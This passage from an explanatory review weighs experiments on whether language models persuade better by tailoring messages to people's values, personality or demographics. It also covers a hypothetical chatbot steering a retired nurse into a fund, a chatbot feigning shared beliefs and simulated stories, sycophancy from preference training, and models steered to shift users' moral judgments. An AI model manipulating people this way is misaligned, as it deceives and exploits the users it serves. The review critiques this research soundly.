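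MIT Sloan reported that targeting by several characteristics, such as ideology, age and moral values, added no measurable benefit to the gain from targeting by one, such as party. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", by which he seems to have meant targeting on many traits at once. People may differ in their responses mainly along one dimension, or further differences may exist but be too small for a model to detect in a trial of ordinary size, since every added trait divides the sample into smaller groups. Also, nobody had written the advertisements to appeal to particular moral values, so knowing people's values was less useful for targeting than it would have been in Feinberg and Willer's experiments.

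Other evidence suggests that the effects of political advertisements vary too little for campaigns to gain much from targeting. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) analyzed 59 randomized experiments on these advertisements and found small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the receiver. If an advertisement has nearly the same small effect on everyone, even a perfect profile of each recipient would add almost nothing to its persuasiveness.

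### From opinions to behavior

The company in the nurse's case earns no commission unless she buys the fund, so changing her opinion of it isn't enough. Mobayed and Sanders (2022), in *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, measured both opinion and behavior. In 2019 they divided 1,076 British participants into five groups. Four groups each read a text about refugees written around care, fairness, loyalty or sanctity, and the fifth read about unrelated matters. Everyone then answered three questions about their attitudes, chose whether to sign a petition for or against admitting more refugees, and could give 20 pence of their £1 payment to a refugee charity.

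The care and fairness versions increased support for a fictional pro-refugee politician. No version changed concern about refugee numbers or support for a policy of admitting 5% more refugees. No version affected whether participants signed the petition or donated, whatever their moral values. The loyalty and sanctity versions did not persuade the people who scored high on those values, for whom the researchers had written them. Overall, stated support was a poor guide to action, since 65% of participants said they favored the policy but only 33% signed the petition for it.

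Mobayed and Sanders describe their results as a failure to replicate two earlier successes, one of which had increased support for environmental policies by presenting them as a way to preserve American traditions. Their study was not a close replication, since the country, topic and texts were all different. More than twice as many participants supported Labour as the Conservatives, so fewer people were a match for the loyalty and sanctity versions. The researchers also admit that their control group was badly chosen, because its texts did not mention refugees, and they left it out of most of the analysis. With about 215 people in each group, a comparison of two versions had less than an even chance of detecting a difference in signing of less than about 9 percentage points, so the study rules out a dramatic effect on behavior but not a modest one.

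The wider evidence is also unclear. In the 702 experiments, matching had positive average effects on both attitudes and observed behavior. But *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a review of messages that appeal to people's sense of moral obligation, describes the evidence on behavior as mixed.

### Why a match might persuade

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why matched arguments can persuade. The simplest is a sense of fit. An argument that agrees with what a person already believes "feels right" to her, and she extends that feeling to the conclusion. Jansson and Strimling add that a matched argument for an unwelcome position creates a conflict between her position and her values. She changes her mind about the policy because that is easier than changing her mind about right and wrong. Another proposed mechanism is ease of processing. A reader follows an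 argument in familiar terms with less effort, and may take that ease as a sign that the argument is sound.

Another possibility is that people read a message more carefully when they see that it concerns something they care about. In that case, matching should help a strong argument and expose a weak one, and the nurse would be more likely to ask how the fund did in its worst year. If matching works through fit or ease, it could help a weak argument just as much as a strong one. Whether value-matched framing helps people judge or bypasses their judgment therefore depends partly on which mechanism dominates, and the experiments described here did not separate them.

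A matched message may also work because of what it implies about the speaker. Jansson and Strimling suggest that progressive candidates who talk about loyalty succeed with conservatives partly because they sound less like members of the other camp. Finally, some of the apparent benefit may come only from not provoking people. In another experiment by Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 689 people read about a chance to volunteer at a recycling facility. Some descriptions mentioned a drawback that clashed with one of the reader's own reasons for volunteering, such as the stigma of working with waste for someone who cared about social approval. These readers felt more frustration and anger than people who read about a general drawback, and were less willing to volunteer. The more important the threatened reason was to them, the less willing they were.

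### From human writers to language models

Readers in these experiments responded to text, and there is no obvious reason why the same text should work differently when a model has written it. So the warning about mismatched comparisons also applies to messages written by models, and one or two well-chosen traits may still capture most of the persuasive benefit of using a profile.

It is harder to infer from these experiments how much matching would help when a language model writes the messages. Researchers usually wrote two or three versions of a message and sorted people into as many groups. A model can combine values in ways no researcher tried, so it might persuade a conservative who cares equally about fairness and tradition better than either standard version would. But a model can also write a better generic message, which could reduce the gain from tailoring.

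Human writers also controlled more tightly what changed between versions. Jansson and Strimling made their paired arguments nearly equal in length and checked that each used the vocabulary of the intended values. A model given a profile and few other instructions may change the facts, length and tone along with the values, and any of these could account for a difference in persuasion. A chatbot can also adjust to its reader, which a fixed text cannot do. If it misjudges the nurse, her reply can reveal the mistake, and its next message can appeal to something else.

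## Experiments with single messages written by language models

The simplest way to test how well a model matches messages to people is to have it write one text, show it to one person and record the response. Much of the debate about such messages began with three 2024 articles, which used models that developers have since replaced. Two of the three relied mainly on asking people how persuasive a message seemed.

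### How people rated matched messages

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, gave GPT-3 and ChatGPT single-sentence prompts. For example, they asked for one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". They used four of the Big Five personality traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness) and left out the fifth, neuroticism. Participants saw both versions side by side, marked on an 11-point scale which one they found more effective, and filled in a personality questionnaire.

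The table shows how many standard deviations preferences shifted toward the matching version for each standard deviation higher that people scored on the trait.

| Trait | iPhone ads (120 people) | iPhone ads (471 people) | Sneaker ads (192 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
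| Agreeableness | −0.17 (not significant) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Openness and extraversion predicted preferences in all three sets of ads, while agreeableness predicted them in none. Matz and colleagues suggest that models may have had more text to learn from about openness and extraversion because these traits are the easiest to observe. When the team repeated the iPhone test with four times as many people, the three significant effects shrank by between a quarter and just over half. Effects often shrink in this way when the first study is small.

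The 192 people who rated the sneaker ads also read five short speeches in favor of climate action, each written by ChatGPT for people who score high on one of the five moral foundations. The fairness speech was about poor communities that suffer most from climate change. The loyalty speech was about protecting "the people and places that you love". It also promised a future "both loyal and resilient", as if the model had inserted a keyword instead of basing the argument on the value. Participants divided 100 points among the speeches by how persuasive they found each one.

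People who scored one standard deviation higher on fairness gave the fairness speech 0.25 standard deviations more points (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.40). The increases were 0.22 for authority (0.07 to 0.37) and 0.17 for loyalty (0.02 to 0.32). There was no reliable effect for care or purity. There was also none for messages about exercise that ChatGPT had matched to people's regulatory focus, meaning whether they care more about achieving good outcomes or preventing bad ones (0.12, −0.03 to 0.27).

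These points measure rated persuasiveness. Each person had 100 to divide among the speeches, so the points show which speech a person preferred to the others, but not whether any speech changed their mind about climate policy. A sender might not have needed the moral questionnaire, because political ideology alone predicted how many points people gave to the care and fairness speeches combined, with an effect of 0.22.

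Matching had less effect on what people said they would pay than on their ratings. When participants rated the iPhone ads one at a time, those who scored a standard deviation higher on extraversion said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverted ad. In a stricter test, 320 people each saw only one iPhone ad and one climate speech. They still rated matched messages as more effective, with effects of 0.25 and 0.23, but the effects on what they would pay or donate were only 0.04 and 0.08, and neither was significant. The team also found no sign that matching worked less well when readers knew a model had written the ads. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, reached a similar conclusion about warnings on political ads.

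Political advertisements were the subject of a second set of experiments, by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. They took ten real Facebook ads shown to British users and had a statistical model estimate how much each would appeal to people high in openness. For every reader and ad, they calculated a mismatch:

mismatch = |z(reader's openness) − z(ad's openness)|

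where z is the distance from the average in standard deviations. In samples of 440 and 804 people, each extra unit of mismatch lowered an ad's rated persuasiveness by 0.07 and 0.08 points on a five-point scale.

The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite political ads in a high-openness and a low-openness version, and showed each model's ads to about 800 people. Each unit of mismatch now lowered scores by 0.01 points with GPT-3, which was not quite significant, and by 0.03 points with ChatGPT. GPT-3's weaker result may reflect weaker steering, since its high- and low-openness versions differed in estimated openness by only 0.07 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT.

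Simchon and colleagues calculate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. Their simulation counts someone as persuaded if her rating of the ad passes the middle of the scale, which is a much weaker outcome than a changed vote. They defend the use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which rated persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, a real but loose relationship. They also describe the matched ads as more effective than "nonpersonalized" ones, but they tested no generic ads. Every ad suited some readers better than others, so the results don't show how much more effective a matched ad is than a good ad written for everybody.

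### Tailored messages against generic ones

Matz and colleagues included generic ads in their last experiment. They invited back 297 people whose personalities they had measured months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both tailored to the trait on which that person differed most from the average. The team had considered using whole profiles, but found in pretests that ChatGPT, at least in 2023, gave each trait its own sentence and did not blend them into a single appeal as a skilled human writer might.

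People who saw the tailored Rome ad first gave ratings 0.31 standard deviations higher than people who saw a generic one first (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.53), and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. The increase was only $58 when the team compared each person's answers to both ads. Tailored sneaker ads did slightly better than generic ones on every measure, but none of the differences were statistically significant.

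Even the Rome result may be partly due to differences other than personality. The three tailored ads printed in the article run from about 95 to 120 words, while the generic one has about 70 and ends in three hashtags. Longer, livelier ads could have done better with anyone. The experiment could have tested this by showing some participants an ad written for a different personality, but it did not.

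In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words for each participant outside the control group, arguing for one of four political positions. Some messages used one to nine of the reader's own attributes, some used attributes the reader did not have, and some used no information about the reader. Afterwards, all participants answered five questions about the position, so the experiment measured attitudes rather than impressions of the message.

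| Group | Share of participants | Average effect on support |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no message | 10% | – |
| Tailored to the wrong attributes | 10% | 3.12 points |
| Tailored to the reader's attributes | 64% | 4.83 points |
| Generic message | 16% | 6.20 points |

The tailored messages persuaded people, but the generic ones were 1.37 points more persuasive. If tailoring made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time (P = 0.226). This P-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.8 points for the gain from tailoring.

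Results differed widely between the issues that make up this average. Tailored messages did worse than generic ones on sanctions against China (by 4.65 points) and support for NATO (by 2.75 points), and both differences were significant. On digital privacy, tailored messages did 1.65 points better, but this difference was not significant. Messages tailored to the wrong attributes also did just as well there as those tailored to the right ones, so a correct match can't explain the lead. No message had much effect on support for renewable energy, which was already very high.

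Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader did not reliably help either. Each additional attribute was associated with a rise of 0.13 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and no attribute worked better than the others. People aged 46 or older responded more to tailored messages than younger people did.

Hackenburg and Margetts call their generic text the "best message", but GPT-4 wrote it without trying alternatives. A properly tested generic message would probably have beaten the tailored ones by more. To explain their result, the researchers suggest that the best case for a policy may depend little on who is reading it. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what people in a given group believe, or reduced a varied group to its most common opinion and written something stereotyped or off-putting.

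Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) later reached a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. A model's microtargeted messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

### How many people a comparison needs

Some of these null results may only reflect small samples. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each to detect a difference is

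n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the true difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call 80% power. The 2 is there because both groups' averages contain random error. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

| True difference (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
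|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 63 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 |

With about 150 people per group, the comparison of first ads for Rome had 80% power only for differences of about 0.33 or more, close to the observed 0.31. Estimates that reach significance in a small study tend to be too high, because lower ones would have failed the test. The estimate for the sneakers was 0.12, and detecting a true gain of that size would take about 1,100 people per group, so that experiment provides little evidence about whether tailoring sneaker ads works.

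Hackenburg and Margetts had far more participants, but divided them unevenly. About 1,370 read a generic message and 5,500 read a tailored one, which gives roughly the precision of two groups of 2,200. If tailoring had the same effect on every issue, that would be enough to detect a difference of 0.085 standard deviations. But the effect varied so much between issues that the average is less precise. The reported P-value implies a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a true gain would need to be around 3 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The data are still evidence against a gain that large, because the generic messages did better and the upper end of the confidence interval is below 1 point, but a gain of half a point remains possible.

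### "When" or "if"

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality ads, answered Hackenburg and Margetts in a letter, *We need to understand "When" not "If" generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion*. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) report two objections from the letter in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. The first is that GPT-4 did not personalize the messages enough. The second is that a null result was to be expected because simple facts such as age and party are a poor basis for tailoring compared with rich psychological characteristics.

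The complaint about weak personalization has some support, and Hackenburg and Margetts accept it. Readers of tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say the text would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. But a message with too little tailoring should do about as well as a generic one, and on two issues the tailored messages did significantly worse. On NATO, messages written for the right attributes also beat those written for the wrong ones by 4.66 points, so GPT-4's tailoring did affect how readers responded to those messages.

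Hackenburg and Margetts defend their choice of data by arguing that party, race and age have long been known to shape political opinions, and that real campaigns have access to these facts but usually not to psychological scores. This is a good defense for a study of what campaigns can do today, but a weaker one for a study of what a chatbot company could do with months of conversations, like the company whose chatbot advised the retired nurse about her savings.

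The 2024 data cannot show whether psychological profiles would have done better. The evidence that they beat a generic message rests on Matz and colleagues' ads for Rome and sneakers, which showed a significant gain for one of the two products. Matching on moral values was not tested against a generic message, because the climate speeches were compared only with one another. "When, not if" is therefore a reasonable guide to further research, but it assumes an effect that the evidence on moral values had not yet shown.

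In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026), Teeny and Matz classify studies by where the personal data come from, what kind of data they are, how complex the tailoring is and how the message reaches people. An article about this work, Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), says the common theme of existing research is that individualized messages get better results than generic ones. That summary is too generous, given the results of Hackenburg and Margetts and of Argyle and colleagues. The article also suggests that demographic data may be too broad to be very useful. Two sets of experiments published in 2026 are relevant to that suggestion, one using demographics and the other personality.

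### Donation appeals with real money

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) used only demographic data and added a measure of behavior. They sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity. Each participant read six social media posts asking for donations to six different cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three contained a generic post, a post for the reader's own group and a "falsely personalized" post for a group with opposite characteristics. For instance, an older, religious, conservative man would also see a post meant for a young, secular, liberal woman. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or give any part of it to the charities.

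In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts tailored to the reader's group raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely personalized posts raised slightly less. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalized ones. The gain over generic posts was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21), or about a quarter of a cent per post. An ordinary comparison of two groups would need well over a thousand people in each to detect this reliably. Caffier and colleagues detected it with fewer because each person responded to all six posts.

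The team reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment in the second, so the second does not show that the model had become better at tailoring. The human-written posts were new. Students and graduates trained in behavioral science wrote them for the first experiment. For the second, members of the public wrote appeals for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. These writers may have produced much of the gain, although the analysis found no significant difference between human and model posts in how much tailoring helped. Readers in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts at 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness and its generic posts at 4.94.

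In the same ratings, falsely personalized posts by GPT-4.5 scored only 4.55, so a sender who went by ratings would risk a lower score by personalizing, with no gain even if the profile was correct. In the second experiment, however, mismatched appeals raised almost exactly as much in donations as generic ones, averaged over human and model posts, so tailoring would be worthwhile even if the sender often guessed wrong. Neither result is firm enough to plan a campaign on, but the conflict shows that the better policy can depend on which outcome is measured.

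All six charities competed for the same ten cents, so the experiment shows that tailored posts took a larger share but doesn't show whether tailoring made people more generous overall. Having GPT-4.5 rather than a person write the post made about as much difference as tailoring it. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's posts received 13.3% of the bonus and human-written posts received 10.5%.

These results give some support to both sides of the dispute over data. Age, sex, politics and religiosity were enough to produce a gain in one experiment, so demographic tailoring is not bound to fail. But there was no gain in the other experiment, or in any of the ratings of the model's own posts.

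### When the topic matters more than the reader

Tailoring messages to personality data does not always make them more persuasive. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, had GPT-4 write messages about flu vaccination and smartwatches for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. In their first experiment, 189 Chinese adults, nearly all with university degrees, compared the high and low versions of each message. Only one of the four combinations of topic and trait showed a matching effect. Conscientious people preferred the vaccine message written for conscientious people more strongly than others did, by about 0.66 standard deviations for rated persuasiveness and by similar amounts for self-reported changes in attitude and intention.

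Most of the other preferences had little to do with the reader's own personality. People generally preferred the vaccine message written for a "down-to-earth and traditional" reader, and average preferences were 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations from the neutral point. They also tended to prefer the smartwatch ads written for people low in openness and low in conscientiousness. Xu and colleagues found a likely explanation in the texts, where the model had changed the practical reasons for buying the watch along with the style. The smartwatch ad for less open people mentioned health data, calls and payments, while the one for open people described the watch as "a timepiece of art".

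The team uses the term "topic stereotype" for a shared expectation of how a topic should sound. Where that expectation is strong enough, one version is best for everyone and tailoring gains nothing. A topic stereotype can also mislead researchers. If a vaccine message for cautious people does well in a sample that happens to be full of cautious people, researchers may credit the match when the message would have worked on anyone.

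In two further experiments, Xu and colleagues listed the main features of the product or action in the prompt and let GPT-4 vary only the style. Matching effects then appeared across several traits and topics. This partly addresses the worry that a model left to write freely will change the facts along with the framing. It also suggests that Matz and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of matching because their prompts were very short. Stereotypes persisted, however, and people tended to prefer an extraverted style for music festivals and an agreeable one for charitable donations, whatever their own personalities.

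Language models may also improve most on human writers when their appeals suit almost everyone. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 400 people to choose between ads written by a language model and ads written by human experts, all tailored to openness or neuroticism. Participants chose the model's ads 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In a second experiment, with 800 people, the ads used broad principles of persuasion, such as citing an authority or saying that many others had bought the product. Participants chose the model's ads 59.1% of the time, and 63.0% when the ads appealed to authority.

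That contrast fits Hackenburg and Margetts's view that models persuade mainly through strong generic messages, but does not test it directly. The second experiment differed from the first in more than the type of appeal, because it also assessed how well words and images worked together. Both sides in the first experiment wrote tailored ads, so their tie reflects how well each writes them but does not show how much tailoring adds.

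## Experiments with chatbots that argue from a person's values

Because a chatbot can adjust to a person's replies, conversation might make value-matching more accurate. Conversation may also persuade people regardless of which values the chatbot appeals to, through several minutes of attention and answers to their objections. An experiment can separate these effects only if some participants talk to an equally capable chatbot that is given no information about their values.

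### Conversations about transgender rights

Short, nonjudgmental conversations with door-to-door canvassers have reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. This method, called deep canvassing, is expensive because canvassers need a lot of training. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could do similar work. In November 2024 they had American adults fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, then randomly assigned 1,430 of them to a chat of about six exchanges and 1,447 to no conversation.

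The prompt instructed GPT-4o to act as an expert persuader, draw out the person's values, affirm them, and then argue for transgender rights from the moral foundations on which that person had scored highest. One person who valued loyalty read about transgender veterans and families who had stood by a transgender relative. The chatbot cited medical associations' guidelines to someone who valued authority, and told someone who valued purity that many faiths hold all human life sacred.

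In one conversation, the chatbot told a participant that compassion for people who suffer was "a crucial virtue you hold", which nearly repeats a statement from the questionnaire. It later began a sentence with "For those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", as if it shared those beliefs. The prompt also called for simulated personal stories. Both the implied shared beliefs and the simulated stories could mislead people who put more trust in speakers who seem to share their beliefs.

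The table gives the difference between the two groups after the researchers adjusted for dropout and for participants' starting views, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Right after the chat | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward transgender people (0 to 100) | 3.9 points (2.4 to 5.5) | 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.7) |
| Support for transgender rights (standard deviations) | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
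| Willingness to act, such as signing a petition (standard deviations) | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.31) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.17) |

Without any adjustment, the immediate gain in warmth was 5.2 points. A week later, none of the adjusted estimates differed significantly from zero, and Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the effects had largely faded. Their conclusion fits willingness to act, where the estimate fell by about four fifths, better than support for transgender rights, where it hardly changed. The estimate for support lost significance because only 1,155 people answered the second survey, which widened the confidence interval. The true effect on warmth after a week could be zero or as large as it was at first.

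### People who left before the end

Of the people assigned to the chat, 12.2% (about 174) left before finishing the first survey, compared with 1.5% (about 22) of those assigned to no conversation, probably because the chat took time and effort. This difference can make an ineffective chat look effective. Suppose both groups averaged 55 points of warmth at the start and the chat changed nobody's mind. If the 174 people who left the chat group averaged 30 points, those who stayed would average 58.5, and the chat would seem to have added 3.5 points.

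Participants had rated their warmth before the chat, so the researchers could correct for much of this, but not fully for reactions to the chat itself. If some people were so annoyed by the chatbot that they closed the window, the survey lost the people on whom the chatbot had worked worst.

To see how much this dropout could bias the results, Crabtree and colleagues calculated Lee bounds. The method assumes that about 11% of the people who finished in the control group would have quit if they had been given the chat, and it removes that many from the group. The lower bound removes those with the lowest scores, which is an extreme assumption, since people also leave surveys because they are bored or busy. Under that assumption, the chat lowered warmth by 2.0 points and support for rights by 0.14 standard deviations, and only willingness to act still rose, by 0.07.

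### How much GPT-4o matched

Participants who talked with the chatbot differed from the control group in several ways. They had read arguments, spent time on the subject and received polite attention, and the arguments were meant to fit their values. The experiment measures the combined effect of these differences. Crabtree and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of matching arguments to values because no group had a generic conversation.

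The transcripts show that GPT-4o matched its arguments to participants' values less than it was prompted to. The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash score how strongly each chat appealed to each foundation. Fairness scored highest in about nine chats out of ten. Participants who gave loyalty the highest possible score received only about 6 percentage points more emphasis on loyalty than those who gave it the lowest. GPT-4o's two main foundations were the same as the participant's in 36% of chats. They had one in common in 48% and none in 16%.

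Many participants therefore had something close to a standard conversation about fairness. This may have reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness only slightly, since arguments from care and fairness worked about as well on conservatives as on liberals in Jansson and Strimling's experiment.

Better-matched chats were associated with larger immediate gains in warmth. Among people who chatted, those whose top two foundations both matched were about 4.8 points warmer afterward than those with no match (standard error 1.9), after adjusting for starting warmth, ideology and other characteristics. The average chat was about 60% of the way from no match to a full match. If the relationship were causal, fully matching every chat would have increased the average gain by about 2 points.

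There are good reasons to doubt that the link between value matching and persuasion is causal. GPT-4o argued from fairness with nearly everyone, so a chat counted as matched mainly when the participant already put fairness and care first. Such people may be easier to persuade of transgender rights, and people who scored high on loyalty, authority or purity did show smaller gains in support for those rights. The team adjusted for fairness and care scores, which helps, but questionnaires measure values imperfectly.

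Participants also influenced the match through their own replies. Someone who opens by writing that everybody deserves equal treatment invites an argument from fairness and is already inclined to agree with it. The chat then looks well matched and successful, but the person's first message may explain both the match and the success. A better test would randomly give GPT-4o the participant's own profile, a stranger's profile or no profile.

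### Does a clash of values backfire?

A chatbot that appeals to the wrong values might push people further toward the view they already held, which researchers call a backfire effect. Large studies of factual corrections have found this to be rare. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* that it may be more common when values clash.

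One experiment's analysis included 336 Americans who rated how much the government should spend on defense, from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase). Each participant then exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots and gave a second rating. One chatbot argued for lower spending, another for higher spending, and the third stayed neutral. Average ratings fell by 0.44 points after the chatbot that argued for lower spending and by 0.25 after the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 after the one that argued for higher spending. Only the change after the chatbot that argued for higher spending differed significantly from the change after the neutral one, by 0.43 points, or nearly 0.4 standard deviations.

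Of the two persuasive chatbots, one argued for cutting defense spending and the other for raising it, although Wise and colleagues present the experiment as a test of framing alone, with the same facts in every conversation. Both chatbots had instructions to appeal to fiscal conservatism, the first by urging lower deficits and the second by defending essential spending. The first also emphasized schools and health care, while the second emphasized a strong defense and a stable economy. The values therefore changed whenever the policy did. A liberal who resisted the case for more defense spending may have disliked the values behind it or simply opposed the increase. To find out which, the researchers would have needed to argue for each policy from at least two sets of values, such as a pacifist and a fiscal case for cuts.

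The ratings also give little sign of a backfire. The table shows how many people in each political group changed their rating.

| | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot for more spending | Chatbot for less spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals who raised their rating | 13% | 37% | 11% |
| Liberals who lowered it | 13% | 11% | 35% |
| Conservatives who raised their rating | 26% | 48% | 34% |
| Conservatives who lowered it | 17% | 12% | 23% |

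The share of people who raised their rating was higher with the chatbot that argued for more spending than with the neutral chatbot, by 24 percentage points among liberals and 23 among conservatives. Slightly fewer liberals lowered their rating than with the neutral chatbot, although liberals were the group it should have repelled. The paper counts 32 of these 62 liberals as cases of backfire, but 32 is exactly the number whose rating stayed the same.

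The evidence that the chatbot backfired among conservatives is a little stronger. After talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 of 35 raised their rating, compared with 9 of 35 after talking to the neutral one. Chance could easily produce a difference of three people. The paper also describes eight of those 12 as having chosen a lower figure, so the count of 12 is also uncertain.

Some participants' language clearly did harden. One conservative began by saying that defense spending should rise because the world is unsafe, and afterwards called defense "a very huge necessity for citizens". Others cursed at the chatbot. But people can become angrier or more emphatic in an argument without changing what they want the government to do. The experiment could also have missed some backfire, because 178 of the 514 people recruited had connection problems, sent too few messages or did not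 finish the survey. Some of them may have found the chatbot's values offensive.

An experiment with politically biased models is evidence against backfire. As Wise and colleagues summarize it, Fisher and colleagues (2025) had people discuss policies and divide up a budget with the help of models that leaned toward one party. Participants moved toward the model's bias even when it went against their own party. Those who recognized the bias were hardly less influenced, and knowing more about AI helped only a little. The biased models differed mainly in their framing, such as whether they presented an issue in terms of security or fairness. As in the defense study, the frame came with a political position, so we can't tell from the result how much the frame contributed.

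People may also ignore a chatbot that disagrees with them. In a University of Michigan experiment described in Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, 482 American adults made a choice in a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a cheating partner. An AI response then either supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made people more confident in their choice, while a challenge did not significantly reduce their confidence. The researchers did not try to match the responses to people's values, but the result suggests that when a sender misjudges someone, the message will more often have no effect than strengthen that person's opposition. However, people whom the AI had challenged were less interested in using it for similar conversations.

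### Feeling understood

A matched argument may persuade people partly by making them feel understood by the speaker. A 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* examined this idea with chatbot recommendations. According to beppegrillo.it, the blog of the Italian comedian and politician Beppe Grillo, the researchers gave people the same recommendation in wording closer to or further from their own moral foundations. The closer wording made people more likely to accept the recommendation and more willing to pay for the service it promoted. The effect was strongest among those with firm political views. People who read the closer wording also felt more understood, and those who felt more understood tended to be more likely to accept the recommendation and more willing to pay.

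This experiment is most like the retired nurse's case because the chatbot was promoting something to buy. The blog gives no sample size or effect sizes, and the comparison it describes was with a worse match, not a good generic recommendation.

It is hard to show that feeling understood causes persuasion, because the persuasion may come first. Someone who has just accepted a chatbot's recommendation may decide that it must have understood her. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot summarize a person's values accurately and then argue from something unrelated to them. If the summary alone made the argument more persuasive, feeling understood would be part of the cause. A value profile could then make a chatbot more persuasive even when its argument isn't based on the person's values.

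Agreement may also make people feel understood. In the Michigan experiment, people whose reasoning the AI had challenged rated it as more like a machine and less able to understand emotions. A company might therefore make customers feel understood through flattery alone, without a profile of their values. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that their models became more sycophantic when trained on what people liked. The nurse could be right that the chatbot knows a great deal about her family, but she couldn't infer from that whether the fund is a good investment.

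Tomaino (2026) concludes in *From People to Prompts* that people see little point in arguing with AI, an explanation that does not involve values. In his team's studies, participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against their view. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others a person. Those who thought it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought it had no real opinions or only fixed ones.

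If he is right, part of a chatbot's persuasive power comes from what people believe about chatbots, and a generic chatbot has the same advantage as a matched one. This advantage would contribute to any effect that researchers measure by comparing people who talked to a chatbot with people who didn't, as Crabtree and colleagues did. But it may depend on the topic, since few people care as much about when to exercise as about military spending, and some participants in the defense study argued furiously.

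### Models steered to a moral stance

In two experiments from 2026, researchers steered a model to a moral position and measured whether people's moral judgments moved toward it. In neither experiment did they tailor the arguments to a profile of the participant's values. The experiments are relevant here because a chatbot that can change a person's values would not be limited to selling her things that fit the values she already has.

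For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that morality consists of rules that hold whatever the consequences. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one version, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

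The team measured both moral inclinations with a method called process dissociation. A single dilemma cannot separate them, because someone who refuses to harm one person to save five might have a strong commitment to rules or a weak interest in consequences. In its standard form, the method therefore uses two kinds of dilemma. In congruent dilemmas, the harm does no good overall, so both moral views reject it. In incongruent dilemmas, the harm produces the better outcome, and only the rule against harm speaks against it. The two scores are

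U = P(reject harm | congruent) − P(reject harm | incongruent)

D = P(reject harm | incongruent) / (1 − U)

where U is the utilitarian inclination and D the deontological one. If a person rejects 90% of the harmful acts in congruent dilemmas and 50% in incongruent ones, U is 0.4 and D is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Someone who rejects 90% in both has a U of zero, because the consequences make no difference to her judgments.

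Each model increased the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this decay slight, although the deontological difference had shrunk by about two fifths. In a second experiment, the change in people's moral inclinations also affected how they judged social and political policies.

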